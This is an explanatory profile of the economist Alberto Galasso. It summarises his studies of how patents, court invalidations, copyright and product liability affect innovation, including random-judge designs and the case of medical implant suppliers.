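# Alberto Galasso, economist of patents, liability and innovation

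## Who is Alberto Galasso, and what does he study?

Alberto Galasso is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where he is Professor of Strategic Management and holds the Anthony S. Fell Chair in New Technologies and Commercialization. He works on the economics of innovation: why firms invent, how they manage their inventions, and how they buy, sell and license technology. In most of his best-known papers, he studies how legal rules change the amount and kind of innovation firms undertake.

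Patent law and tort law matter most in this work. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, usually twenty years from the application. In return, the inventor must publish how the invention works. A tort is a wrongful act that causes harm, and the person or firm responsible is liable to pay for that harm. A surgeon who injures a patient by operating carelessly commits a tort, and a company whose hip implant breaks inside a patient may also commit one. Product liability is the part of tort law that holds sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products.

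Theory alone does not settle whether patent law or liability law encourages or discourages innovation. A patent rewards the first inventor, but it can also obstruct cumulative innovation, in which others build on the first invention. The prospect of injury lawsuits makes a risky product more expensive to sell, and a firm may respond by abandoning it or designing a safer one. Galasso has written some pure theory, but he relies mainly on data to study these questions.

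### Education and posts

Galasso earned a bachelor's degree in economics and management at the University of Udine in Italy and a master's in economics at the Université Catholique de Louvain in Belgium, according to his University of Toronto profile, *Alberto Galasso*. He was a tutorial fellow at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 2005 to 2007 and received his PhD there in 2007.

His thesis, *Bargaining Power in Technology Licensing and Cross-Licensing*, was about the terms on which firms let one another use their patents. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry on Galasso lists two advisers, the economists Andrea Prat and Mark Schankerman, while RePEc Genealogy, a similar database for economists, lists only Prat. Both databases rely partly on corrections from users, so Schankerman probably helped supervise the thesis, but this is not certain.

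In an early paper, *Broad Cross-License Agreements and Persuasive Patent Litigation* (2007), Galasso modelled two firms that can either fight over their patents in court or sign a broad cross-licence, an agreement that lets each use the other's technology. Firms that had sunk a lot of money into assets useful only for one technology had less reason to litigate and delay a deal. Those with a middling amount at stake tended to go through wasteful "persuasive litigation" before signing. Data on the American semiconductor industry fitted the model's predictions.

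Galasso joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor in 2007 and became an associate professor in 2013 and a full professor in 2019. For much of that time his home department was at the Mississauga campus, and he was cross-appointed to Rotman. He directed the Master of Management of Innovation programme from 2012 to 2017, according to the Rotman School of Management's *Alberto Galasso*, and was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014–15. Before the Fell Chair he held the Rotman Chair in Life Sciences Commercialization, which some biographies still list.

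He is also a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, and a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European one. Both are affiliations held alongside a job elsewhere. The NBER has more than 1,700 affiliates, most of them at North American universities, and about 80 percent are research associates, the rank open to people with tenure, according to the NBER's *Affiliated Scholars*. Directors of its research programmes recommend candidates, and the board makes the appointments. The affiliations therefore indicate standing among other economists, but they do not mean that either body endorses his conclusions.

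Because Galasso is affiliated with the NBER, many of his studies have two dates. The bureau circulates working papers for comment, and the journal version can follow much later. His main study of medical implants, written with Hong Luo, came out as a working paper in 2018 and as an article in 2022.

Galasso co-edits the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy*. Co-editors typically choose referees for submitted papers and decide which papers to accept. He is also an associate editor of the *Journal of Industrial Economics* and the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*, and sits on the editorial board of the *Strategic Management Journal*. People in these posts mostly referee papers and advise the editors. The Creative Destruction Lab's page *Alberto Galasso* lists him as an economist in the cancer stream at its Toronto and Vancouver sites. The lab, which began at Rotman,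 connects experienced entrepreneurs and investors with young companies trying to turn scientific research into products.

His textbook, *The Management of Innovation* (2024), is written more for managers of such firms than for other economists. According to the New Books Network's summary, it divides the subject into managing technology that a firm already has and creating new technology, and works through the trade-offs at each stage. It also introduces intellectual property and patent analytics, the use of patent records to inform business decisions.

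### Collaborators

Eighteen of the 23 journal articles on Galasso's own publication list have co-authors, and the partnerships divide fairly neatly by subject.

His work with Schankerman, an LSE professor who specialises in intellectual property, is mainly about patents. Schankerman's page, *Mark Schankerman*, lists five joint articles between 2010 and 2024. The best known, from 2015, is about what happens to later innovation when a court strikes down a patent. Others are about the market for patents (with Carlos Serrano as a third author), firms that leave an industry after losing patent rights, and the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges licences so that other manufacturers can supply patented drugs to developing countries.

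Galasso writes about injury and liability with Hong Luo of Harvard Business School. Their first joint article, in 2017, was about reforms to tort law. They went on to study medical implants and radiation from diagnostic scanners, and they worked with Brooklynn Zhu on laboratory safety and the productivity of researchers. Their 2019 book chapter on robots and tort liability extended this work to artificial intelligence.

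Galasso has studied the geography of innovation with Ajay Agrawal, a Rotman colleague who founded the Creative Destruction Lab. They wrote one article with Iain Cockburn and Alexander Oettl about why some regions innovate more than others, looking at small firms near large laboratories, and another with Oettl about roads. Agrawal also co-edited the volume that includes the robots chapter.

With Stefano Comino and Clara Graziano, Galasso has studied the economic history of Renaissance Venice, which passed one of the world's first general patent laws in 1474. They have examined how market power shaped the use of patents there and, in a 2025 article, how censorship by the Catholic Inquisition affected creative work. Galasso has also developed theories of innovation prizes and government patent buyouts with Matthew Mitchell and Gabor Virag. He has turned to copyright in his latest papers, which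 include one he wrote alone on infringement and one with El Hadi Caoui on the licensing of songs that have several owners.

Galasso studied the psychology of chief executives with Timothy Simcoe of Boston University. That study is not about courts, but it is a good example of the methods Galasso uses elsewhere.

### Measuring innovation: the study of overconfident chief executives

Innovation has no natural unit, so economists usually measure it by counting patents. But most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so a simple count can mislead. Economists therefore use citations as a rough weight for a patent's importance. A patent cites earlier patents on related inventions, much as a scholarly article cites earlier work, and if many later patents cite an invention, others have probably built on it. For this reason, citations also serve as a measure of cumulative innovation.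 They are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add references that the inventor may never have seen, and an improvement that nobody patents leaves no citation.

Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, used the measure to ask whether chief executives who overrate their own prospects lead their firms to innovate more. They began with a small model in which nobody knows whether a given CEO is talented. The market puts the chance at one half, while an overconfident CEO puts it at (1 + *o*)/2, where *o* runs from 0 (no overconfidence) to 1. If the CEO tries something new, success suggests talent and raises future pay, while failure suggests a lack of it and drives the CEO out of the firm. A talented CEO succeeds with probability *p* and an untalented one with the lower probability *αp*, where *α* falls as competition grows. Overconfident CEOs put too much weight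 on *p*, so they accept gambles that others would decline. The model also predicts a larger effect in competitive industries, because talent makes more difference there. With no competition at all, *α* equals 1, so talent does not change the odds of success and overconfidence does not affect the decision.

To test this, they used a measure of overconfidence from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. Large firms pay their CEOs partly in stock options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. A CEO cannot sell the options or legally bet against the firm's shares, and usually has a great deal of other wealth in the same company, so a cautious CEO would exercise the options and sell the shares once the price had risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classed CEOs as overconfident if they still held options five years before expiry even though the share price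 had risen by at least 67 percent. Inside knowledge does not seem to explain why these CEOs waited, since they earned no more by doing so than they would have by investing the money in a stock index.

Galasso and Simcoe matched this measure to the patents of 290 large American firms with 627 CEOs between 1980 and 1994. They classified 168 CEOs as overconfident and 136 as not. The rest could not be classified, for instance because their tenure was too short. With adjustments only for industry and year, overconfident CEOs had roughly twice as many citation-weighted patents as the others. Much of that gap reflected the firms they ran. It shrank to 48 percent after adjusting for each firm's earlier patenting, and to 28 percent after also adjusting for firm size, past research spending and the CEO's age and tenure. The association was stronger in more competitive industries, as the model predicts.

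Even the smaller gap does not show that overconfidence causes innovation, because firms choose their CEOs, and a growing company may attract confident people. Galasso and Simcoe addressed this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the firms and of any shock that hit both groups equally. They compared 28 cases in which an overconfident CEO replaced one who was not overconfident, or whom they could not classify, with firms where the new CEO was not overconfident. Citation-weighted patents rose by 55 percent more in the first group than in the second.

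The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the affected group had been left alone, and the evidence for this is thinner. Galasso and Simcoe found no statistically significant difference in the trends before the change of CEO. But the estimated trend was about twice as steep in the firms about to get an overconfident CEO, and with only 28 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The number of patents, not weighted by citations, rose only 17 percent more in these firms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the effect came from patents that drew more citations, which fits Galasso and Simcoe's view that overconfident CEOs take their firms in new technical directions.

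They also considered whether causation might run the other way, with a run of good inventions making the CEO overconfident. Two results count against that. The link was stronger for CEOs who were also chairman and president, and so had more power to change course, and innovation was significantly higher only after a CEO had first held on to options in the way that marks overconfidence. Neither result rules out the possibility that a board had already chosen a bold new strategy and hired a bold CEO to carry it out. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2011, reports a "robust positive association", which describes the evidence fairly. That association still matters when judging such managers, because Malmendier and Tate had linked the same trait to mergers that destroy value.

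Randomly assigning CEOs to firms would settle the matter, but this doesn't happen. In other settings, something close to random assignment does occur, and economists can use it as an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation in a cause that helps them separate its effect from other influences. Suppose a court assigns patent cases to judges by lot, and some judges strike down patents more often than others. Directly comparing the patents that were upheld with those that were struck down would mislead, because the qualities that help a patent survive in court may also affect how many people want to build on it. Those qualities have no influence on which judge is assigned to the case.

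If strict judges strike down 60 of every 100 patents and lenient judges strike down 40, and patents that went before strict judges later receive one more citation each on average, then the 20 extra invalidations account for 100 extra citations, or five each. This reasoning holds only if the judge affects later innovation solely through the ruling. The estimate also applies only to patents whose fate depended on which judge heard the case, not to those that every judge would uphold or every judge would strike down.

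## What did he find about patents, courts and later innovation?

A firm that wants to build on a patented invention usually needs a licence from the owner. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the patent blocks an improvement that might have been valuable. Economists have long disagreed about how often this happens.

The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that patents help cumulative innovation, because the owner can coordinate later research and stop rivals from racing to make the same improvement. In 1995 the economists Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed that a patent does not hold up worthwhile follow-on work if the two sides bargain efficiently. Others worried about products with many patented parts, where a firm must reach a deal with every owner. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) put these views into one small model and used American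 court rulings to test which fits the facts.

### Why theory does not settle the question

In the model, a first, or "upstream", inventor has developed a technology, and two identical "downstream" firms could each develop an improvement on it. The improvement costs *S* to develop and is worth either a high amount, *H*, or a low amount, *L*. The downstream firms know which, but the first inventor knows only the probability *q* that the value is high. Only one firm can patent the improvement. If both invest, each has an even chance of getting the patent and loses money on average, because half the improvement's value is less than *S*.

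If the original technology has no patent, neither firm needs a licence, but each may hold back for fear that the other will invest too. In equilibrium, each firm invests in an improvement of value *v* with probability 2(*v* − *S*)/*v*, so sometimes neither invests and a profitable improvement is never developed. A patent owner avoids this problem by licensing only one firm, but must set the fee without knowing what the improvement is worth. Any firm will pay *L* − *S*. A fee of *H* − *S* brings in more, but a firm with a low-value improvement will refuse it. The owner asks for the higher fee when *q*(*H* − *S*) exceeds *L* − *S*.

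Suppose the improvement costs 10 and is worth either 16 or 12. If the two values are equally likely, the patent owner earns more by asking for a fee of 6 and losing half the deals, which brings in 3 on average, than by asking for 2 and always making a deal. The improvement then happens 50 percent of the time with a patent and about 75 percent of the time without one. If the higher value has only a 20 percent chance, the owner asks for 2 and the improvement always happens, compared with 63 percent of the time without a patent. If it has a 95 percent chance, the improvement happens 95 percent of the time with a patent and 92 percent without one. A patent can therefore block later work when the owner is very unsure what that work is worth, and can help it otherwise.

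### Random judges as a natural experiment

Two influential earlier studies had found that intellectual property reduced follow-on research by roughly 20 to 40 percent, but both were about biomedical science. To cover many fields, Galasso and Schankerman collected rulings on patent validity by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all American patent appeals, from its founding in 1982 to the end of 2008. Their sample has 1,357 rulings on 1,258 patents. They counted a patent as invalidated if the court struck down at least one of its claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers, and this happened in 39 percent of the rulings.

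A simple comparison shows no significant difference in later citations between patents that survived in court and those that did not. But this comparison can hide an effect of the rulings, because owners spend more to defend patents on promising technologies.

The court's method of assigning judges offers a way round this. A computer program picks three judges for each case at random, subject to their availability and to a rule that every judge should hear a representative mix of the court's work. The share of cases in which a judge voted to invalidate ranged from 24 to 76 percent. Since the majority decides, Galasso and Schankerman used the three judges' records to calculate the probability that at least two would vote against the patent. For judges who vote to invalidate in 50, 40 and 30 percent of cases, that probability is 35 percent. They left the case at hand out of each judge's record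 so that its facts could not influence the probability calculated for it.

Panels with a higher score struck down more patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score made invalidation about five percentage points more likely for otherwise similar patents. The score was unrelated to a patent's age, field, number of claims or earlier citations, as one would expect if the program assigns judges at random.

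They measured later innovation by counting citations from other owners' patents in the five years after the ruling. American applicants must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has struck them down.

### Where patents blocked later work

Invalidation raised citations by about 50 percent on average, though the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 percent to about 120 percent. The estimate also depends on how the judges' records are used. Using the panel's score directly gives an increase of more than 200 percent, with a much larger margin of error. Galasso and Schankerman preferred a two-step version that first predicts each patent's chance of invalidation, which is more efficient when the cause being studied, here invalidation, is a yes-or-no event.

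Citations rose measurably only after the first two years following a court's invalidation of a patent, and the effect lasted until about the seventh year. The delay fits the explanation that firms the patent had kept out started new research and later patented the results. Publicity from the court case would probably have caused an earlier increase that faded faster, and adjusting for press coverage made almost no difference to the estimate. Invalidation had no effect on patents more than 15 years old, which were close to expiring and had little power left to block anyone.

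Some of the increase could also have come from firms switching from a similar technology that was still under patent to the newly free one. Galasso and Schankerman used a text-matching program to look for the closest substitutes. Citations to the two best matches fell by about 15 percent, which would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

Invalidation had no detectable effect on citations for most patents. A minority of patents account for the average increase, mainly in fields where a product combines many patented parts and many different owners hold the patents. Invalidation raised citations by an estimated 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203 percent in electronics, and 178 percent in computers and communications. It had no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies.

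The electronics result is the weakest of these. The percentages come from a calculation that pools all the fields and adjusts for complexity and concentration of ownership. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field separately, they still found the effects in medical instruments and computers, but the electronics estimate was negative and too imprecise to be informative.

In medicine, innovation can also be measured without citations, because companies must register new products and trials. After a court invalidated a medical instrument patent, applications to the US Food and Drug Administration for related devices increased. After a court invalidated a drug patent, the number of related clinical trials did not change significantly. Both results agree with the citation data.

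Firm size mattered even more than the field. Galasso and Schankerman classed a patent owner as large if it had received more than 102 patents in the previous five years, and a citing firm as small if it had received about five or fewer. When a large firm lost a patent, citations from small firms rose by about 520 percent, mostly because more small firms began to build on the invention. They found no significant effect for any other pairing of firm sizes. These results are consistent with the 50 percent average, since about a fifth of the owners were large and about half of the citing firms were small.

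One likely reason is that two large firms can trade access to each other's patents, as in the cross-licences that Galasso studied early in his career. A small firm has little to trade and fewer resources to fight a lawsuit.

### Removing a patent is different from never granting one

These results do not support abolishing patents in computing, because every inventor in the sample did the original research expecting a patent. The court took it away years later, when the invention already existed. If inventors knew from the start that they would get no patent, some would not do the research, and there would be less to build on. Small firms would also lose a way of showing investors that they have something valuable, and inventors would turn towards work they could keep secret. Galasso and Schankerman therefore recommended making licensing easier in the fields where it fails and advised against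 weakening patents generally.

In *Patent Rights, Innovation and Firm Exit* (2018), they again used the random-judge design, with cases from the same court, to study how losing a patent affects its owner. Owners patented less afterward. The drop came from smaller firms, especially those facing many large competitors, and some of them stopped innovating in the field altogether. So invalidation can hurt small firms that depend on their own patents, even though it can help those that want to build on a large firm's patent.

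### A smaller effect in Europe

The closest comparison comes from the European Patent Office, where anyone except the owner can challenge a patent within nine months of its grant. Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, found that invalidation there raised later citations by 16 percent on average. They also had a source of near-random variation, which was whether the three examiners deciding a challenge included the one who granted the patent. Panels that include this examiner are less likely to invalidate.

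| | Galasso and Schankerman | Gaessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | European Patent Office |
| Patents studied | 1,258 | 38,405 |
| Share of all granted patents | About 0.05% | About 6% |
| Typical cost of a dispute | $650,000 to $5.5 million | €6,000 to €50,000 |
| Cases in which at least one claim fell | 39% | 71% |
| Source of near-random variation | Which judges hear the case | Whether the original examiner sits on the panel |
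| Average rise in citations | About 50% | About 16% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the patents in the two samples. Few owners would spend millions of dollars on an appeal over a minor invention, whereas a European challenge is cheap. Gaessler and colleagues (2023) repeated their analysis in an appendix on the most valuable quarter of their patents and found an increase of about 39 percent. Chance may explain some of the rest, since the American estimate has a wide confidence interval that includes the European one.

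The two studies agree less about where the blocking occurs. In Europe, the effect appeared in fields where products depend on few patents and was close to zero in complex fields, the reverse of the American pattern. European patents that had also been in infringement lawsuits did follow the American pattern, but that result comes from fewer than 2,400 patents and is only marginally significant. Gaessler and colleagues could not reproduce the 2015 study's finding about large owners and small followers, or explain the difference, so that finding needs more evidence before anyone bases policy on it.

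They also found that invalidation had its largest effects when the original invention was of low or high value, and less effect in between. A licence for a low-value patent is probably not worth the cost of negotiating it. Gaessler and colleagues argue that owners of high-value patents refuse to license because they would lose more in sales to competitors than they would earn in licence fees.

Galasso and Schankerman attributed much of the blocking to failed bargaining, in which both sides would have gained from a deal they did not reach. The remedy they proposed, cheaper and simpler negotiations, could fix that, but it would do little to sway an owner who is deliberately keeping a rival out.

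### Disputes, sales and pools

Critics of the patent system often point to "patent thickets", in which many owners hold overlapping rights to the technology in one product. In an earlier study of licensing negotiations, *Patent thickets, courts, and the market for innovation* (2010), Galasso and Schankerman asked whether thickets slow the spread of technology by prolonging legal disputes. Their model predicted that firms would settle any single dispute faster when ownership is fragmented, and also when they can better predict what a court will do. Data on patent suits in US district courts from 1975 to 2000 confirmed both predictions. Disputes also became shorter after Congress created the Federal Circuit, whose rulings favoured patent owners and made outcomes less uncertain.

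Patent thickets may still be a problem, because a firm facing one has more negotiations to complete. An earlier version, Galasso and Schankerman (2008), *Patent Thickets and the Market for Innovation*, weighed this effect against the effect of fragmentation on the length of each dispute. It predicted that fragmentation would make less difference to that length once the new court was in place.

*Trading and Enforcing Patent Rights* (2013), written with Mark Schankerman and Carlos Serrano, examines how litigation changes when individual inventors sell their patents. A sale might lead to more lawsuits if the buyer has a business to protect, or fewer if the buyer is better at settling disputes out of court. Inventors do not sell at random, so the economists used changes in capital gains tax as an instrument, since a higher tax discourages sales without directly affecting whether anyone infringes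 the patent. On average, a sale reduced the risk of litigation, so the market for patents can move rights to owners who can enforce them with fewer lawsuits.

In a study published in 2024, Galasso and Schankerman examined the Medicines Patent Pool, which is designed to make licensing easier. Owners of drug patents license them to the pool, which offers generic manufacturers standard licences for a set group of developing countries, so manufacturers do not have to negotiate with each owner. The study compared licensing before and after drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis entered the pool. Licensing rose quickly and substantially. Sales rose by less, partly because each licence covers many countries and a manufacturer may enter only some of them.

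### Copyright

In his two most recent papers on intellectual property, Galasso asks similar questions about songwriters and film-makers, who also build on earlier work. The title of one refers to a famous lawsuit in which a US court held in 2015 that the song "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke, Pharrell Williams and T.I., unlawfully copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". There was no direct evidence of copying, so the court asked whether the defendants had access to Gaye's song and whether the two works were "substantially similar", as Fordham IPLJ's *Un-Blurring the Lines of Copyright Infringement* (2020) explains. Many songwriters feared that such verdicts would deter new music.

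In *The “Blurred Lines” of Copyright Infringement*, Galasso (2025) modelled how the threat of a lawsuit affects how much effort artists put in and how close they stay to existing work. Penalties that are too low encourage copying and draw too many imitators into the market. Excessive penalties lead artists to avoid styles in which they might produce something similar by accident. The model gives an economic reason for the independent creation defence, under which an artist who arrives at a similar work without copying is not liable. It also supports combining lawsuits with compulsory licensing, which lets later artists use a work for a fee without the owner's consent.

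Galasso then fitted the model to a leading music case. Courts awarded damages well above the level needed to deter copying and excessive entry, which suggests that the damages may stifle creativity. This is a calibration, in which the researcher chooses a model's parameters to match known facts, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. Unlike the judge study, it does not measure how artists responded to a ruling.

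In *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing*, Caoui and Galasso (2025) asked whether film-makers are less likely to use a song when several publishers own the rights to it. A film-maker needs permission from the record company that owns the recording and, in practice, from every publisher with a share in the composition. The average number of publishers per song tripled between 1958 and 2021.

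Films are a useful setting because few people would watch a film instead of buying a song that appears in it. Song owners therefore have little reason to refuse a licence for fear of losing sales, a motive that complicates the patent evidence. If film-makers avoid songs with many owners, it is more likely because licences are hard to negotiate.

Caoui and Galasso matched about 23,000 songs from the American Billboard charts to ownership records and film soundtracks. They measured how divided each song's ownership was by squaring the owners' shares and adding them up. A song with one owner scores 1, an even split between two scores 0.5, and a 90–10 split scores 0.82. About 15 percent of songs outside the most divided tenth had appeared in at least one film. Songs in the most divided tenth were about 20 percent less likely to have appeared in one, after adjusting for year, genre and chart success.

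The gap between songs by the same performer was roughly half as large and only marginally significant. It was larger for pop and rock than for other genres. It was clear in comedies, where one recent hit can often replace another, but absent in films about music, where a director may need a particular song.

Divided songs might still differ from others in ways that the records do not capture, so Caoui and Galasso also studied a change in ownership that left the songs themselves unchanged, the 2012 purchase of EMI Music Publishing by a group led by Sony. Film-makers then needed one fewer negotiation to license songs that Sony and EMI had owned jointly, but the merger made no such difference for songs that only one of them had owned. Licensing of the jointly owned songs rose relative to the others, and most of the increase came from songs whose ownership the merger had simplified most. Rough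 calculations suggest that divided ownership noticeably reduces songwriters' licensing income but does little harm to film-makers, who can usually choose another song.

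## Does the risk of being sued reduce innovation?

In 1990 Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor known for his work on competition, called American product liability law "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". He had examined more than 100 industries in the main trading nations, and he recommended overhauling the law. Business groups and some legal scholars have since made the same argument for tort reform, which usually means laws that limit lawsuits or the damages injured people can win. They argue that liability has a chilling effect, meaning that firms abandon useful products for fear of being sued.

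Liability could also push firms towards safer designs. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found support for this among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms that paid more for product liability insurance also invested more in research and development, unless their insurance costs were exceptionally high. The link was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes. This suggests firms were redesigning products to make them safer, as Galasso and Luo explain in a review for Brookings, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms, and insurers may charge more to firms that sell many new and untested products.

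Galasso and Luo looked for events that suddenly changed the risk of lawsuits, or public awareness of a danger, for some technologies or places but not others. Their four main studies are all about medical devices.

### Doctors and malpractice damages

Many US states cap the damages that a patient can win for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used these caps to study medical device patents between 1985 and 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed a cap, some more than once. They compared changes in these states with changes elsewhere and found that inventors applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents when a cap was in force. At the median of 28 patents a year without a cap, that is about four fewer.

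Inventors produced less when doctors had less to fear from lawsuits. Galasso and Luo explain this with a model in which a doctor chooses between a standard device and a new one. Each device has a benefit to the patient, *b*, and a risk of a bad outcome, *r*, both between 0 and 1. The doctor values a device at *b* − *rH*, where *H* is the harm the doctor expects from legal action after a bad outcome. *H* is above zero even for a fully insured doctor, because a malpractice claim takes time, causes stress and can damage a reputation. Seabury and colleagues (2013) calculated that the average American physician spends more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim.

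Suppose the standard device has a benefit of 0.50 and a risk of 0.60. A new device is much safer but works slightly less well, with a risk of 0.30 and a benefit of 0.45. If *H* is 0.40, the doctor values the new device at 0.33 and the standard one at 0.26, so the doctor chooses the new device. If a cap lowers *H* to 0.10, the values become 0.42 and 0.44, and the doctor chooses the standard one. The cap has the opposite effect on a new device that works better but carries more risk. With a benefit of 0.60 and a risk of 0.90, that device is worth 0.24 to the doctor before the cap and 0.51 after it, so the doctor prefers it to the standard device only after the cap. A cap therefore hurts inventors of safer devices and helps inventors of riskier ones. In the model, the harm is larger overall when the standard treatment is risky.

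The data fit this explanation. Patenting fell most in specialties where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and did not change significantly in dentistry or optics. The caps had no significant effect on the most-cited or least-cited fifth of patents. This also makes sense, because doctors will want an excellent device and reject a poor one regardless of the law. Galasso and Luo show in *Physician liability and medical innovation* (2016) that the decline in Michigan and Utah grew for five or six years after the reform.

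Caps in other states made almost no difference to a state's inventors, which is puzzling because device makers sell across the country. Galasso and Luo point out that practising doctors are named as inventors on roughly a fifth of medical device patents, and doctors respond to the law where they work. Patents by local doctors account for a sizable part of the decline. If caps also reduced demand for safer devices nationwide, that would have affected inventors in every state, and a comparison between states would miss it.

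It is less clear whether patients lost anything. Some of the missing patents would have covered devices that doctors wanted mainly as protection against lawsuits, and the study did not measure patients' health. It also deals with doctors' liability, while Porter's complaint was about manufacturers. Galasso and Luo argued that manufacturers were largely unaffected because federal law already protected them from state injury claims. But the extent of that protection was unclear until 2008, and it does not cover devices that reach the market through the easier of the two main federal reviews. Since most of the caps applied to injury lawsuits in general, some of the effect may have come through manufacturers.

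### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vitek's implant in 1983, and it soon became the standard choice of oral surgeons. Several years later, surgeons found that the implants were breaking into fragments and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against using more of them, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy.

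Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but dealing with 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Around the same time, women with silicone breast implants sued the suppliers of the silicone.

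Other suppliers decided the implant business was not worth the risk. DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Companies that made pacemakers and heart valves also lost suppliers, although they had nothing to do with the faulty jaw implants.

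Galasso and Luo used a simple model in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), a draft of their 2022 article on implants, to show why a supplier would leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose no implant maker will pay more than 1 for a unit of material, and demand at price *p* is 1 − *p*. If each unit costs nothing to produce but brings the supplier an expected legal cost of *l*, the most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. The supplier passes half the legal cost on to its customers, and fewer of them can afford to develop new implants. Once *l* is greater than 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving if it earns nearly all its money elsewhere. Implants brought polymer suppliers only 0.005 percent of what they earned in other industries.

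Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical classes. They compared classes made up mostly of implants with the other classes, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that the result would not simply reflect the failures of those products. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant classes averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if the trends had stayed parallel, a fall of 36 percent. Because patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, they also counted applications to the FDA for high-risk devices. Excluding two unusually active pacemaker categories, applications for implants fell by about half relative to those for other devices.

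Implant patenting might have fallen because patients became afraid of implants, or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo tested both explanations by comparing American firms with foreign ones, which faced the same patients and product liability laws when they sold in the United States but could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly compared with patenting by foreign firms. Hospital records showed no clear drop in implant surgery. Patents on the polymers used in implants did not decline, even at the supplier DuPont, so the loss of innovation was among firms downstream.

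In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring suppliers back. It protects a company that supplies raw materials or bulk components for implants, as long as the company does not help design, test or make the implant and its supplies are not defective or dangerous. Four or five years later, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive", because implant makers were also finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. The statistical difference between the periods before and after the Act is also only marginal. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the missing years, so the inventions seem to have been lost rather than delayed.

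Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. They based this on estimates by the economists Matthew Grennan and Ashley Swanson of the value of having one more device to choose from. The figure is rough and does not fully subtract the harm avoided by keeping dangerous implants off the market, so the net loss could be much smaller.

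### Scanners that gave too much radiation

Customers can also push firms to make safer products without any lawsuit against the manufacturer. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had exposed more than 200 patients to as much as eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. A year earlier, it had changed the settings on its computed tomography (CT) scanner, which combines X-ray images to show the inside of the body. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over the next two years.

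The FDA found that the scanners' makers had not broken its rules, and courts cleared them of liability because hospitals had set up the machines incorrectly. Even so, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that the publicity led manufacturers to develop safer technology and launch more new products. According to the Brookings review, patent applications in classes related to radiation safety rose by more than 100 percent between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to other classes of radiation diagnostic technology.

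Manufacturers added dose displays and warnings to prevent similar accidents. They also returned to an old method of building images from X-ray data, which could reduce the radiation dose by up to 80 or 90 percent in some uses. The method had been impractical because it needed a lot of computing time and produced images that looked unfamiliar to radiologists. Hospitals had mainly wanted speed and sharp pictures before the accidents, but they were willing to give up some of both once they knew more about the danger.

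The doubling is a relative figure, so it does not mean that total research doubled. If engineers moved from image quality to radiation safety, the gap between the two would widen even with no extra research. Galasso and Luo also show in the *Online Appendices* (2020) to the study that the FDA took much longer to approve radiation devices after the accidents. Some of the new safety work may therefore have been a response to the regulator rather than to publicity.

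### What happens when manufacturers are sued

Galasso and Luo came closest to testing Porter's complaint directly in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), a working paper on lawsuits against the makers of the products themselves. It was published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026. The study followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. The 2024 version covers 37 mass lawsuits, in which federal courts grouped similar claims under one judge. Together they included more than 215,000 individual cases against 16 of the firms.

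They divided the firms' products into 2,089 narrow categories, such as one type of heart valve, and tracked FDA applications for new products. In categories that faced litigation at some point, a firm had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application in a year without active litigation. During litigation, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. Other firms selling products in the same category also cut back, by about half as much. A typical case lasted seven years, and applications returned to normal around the second year after it ended.

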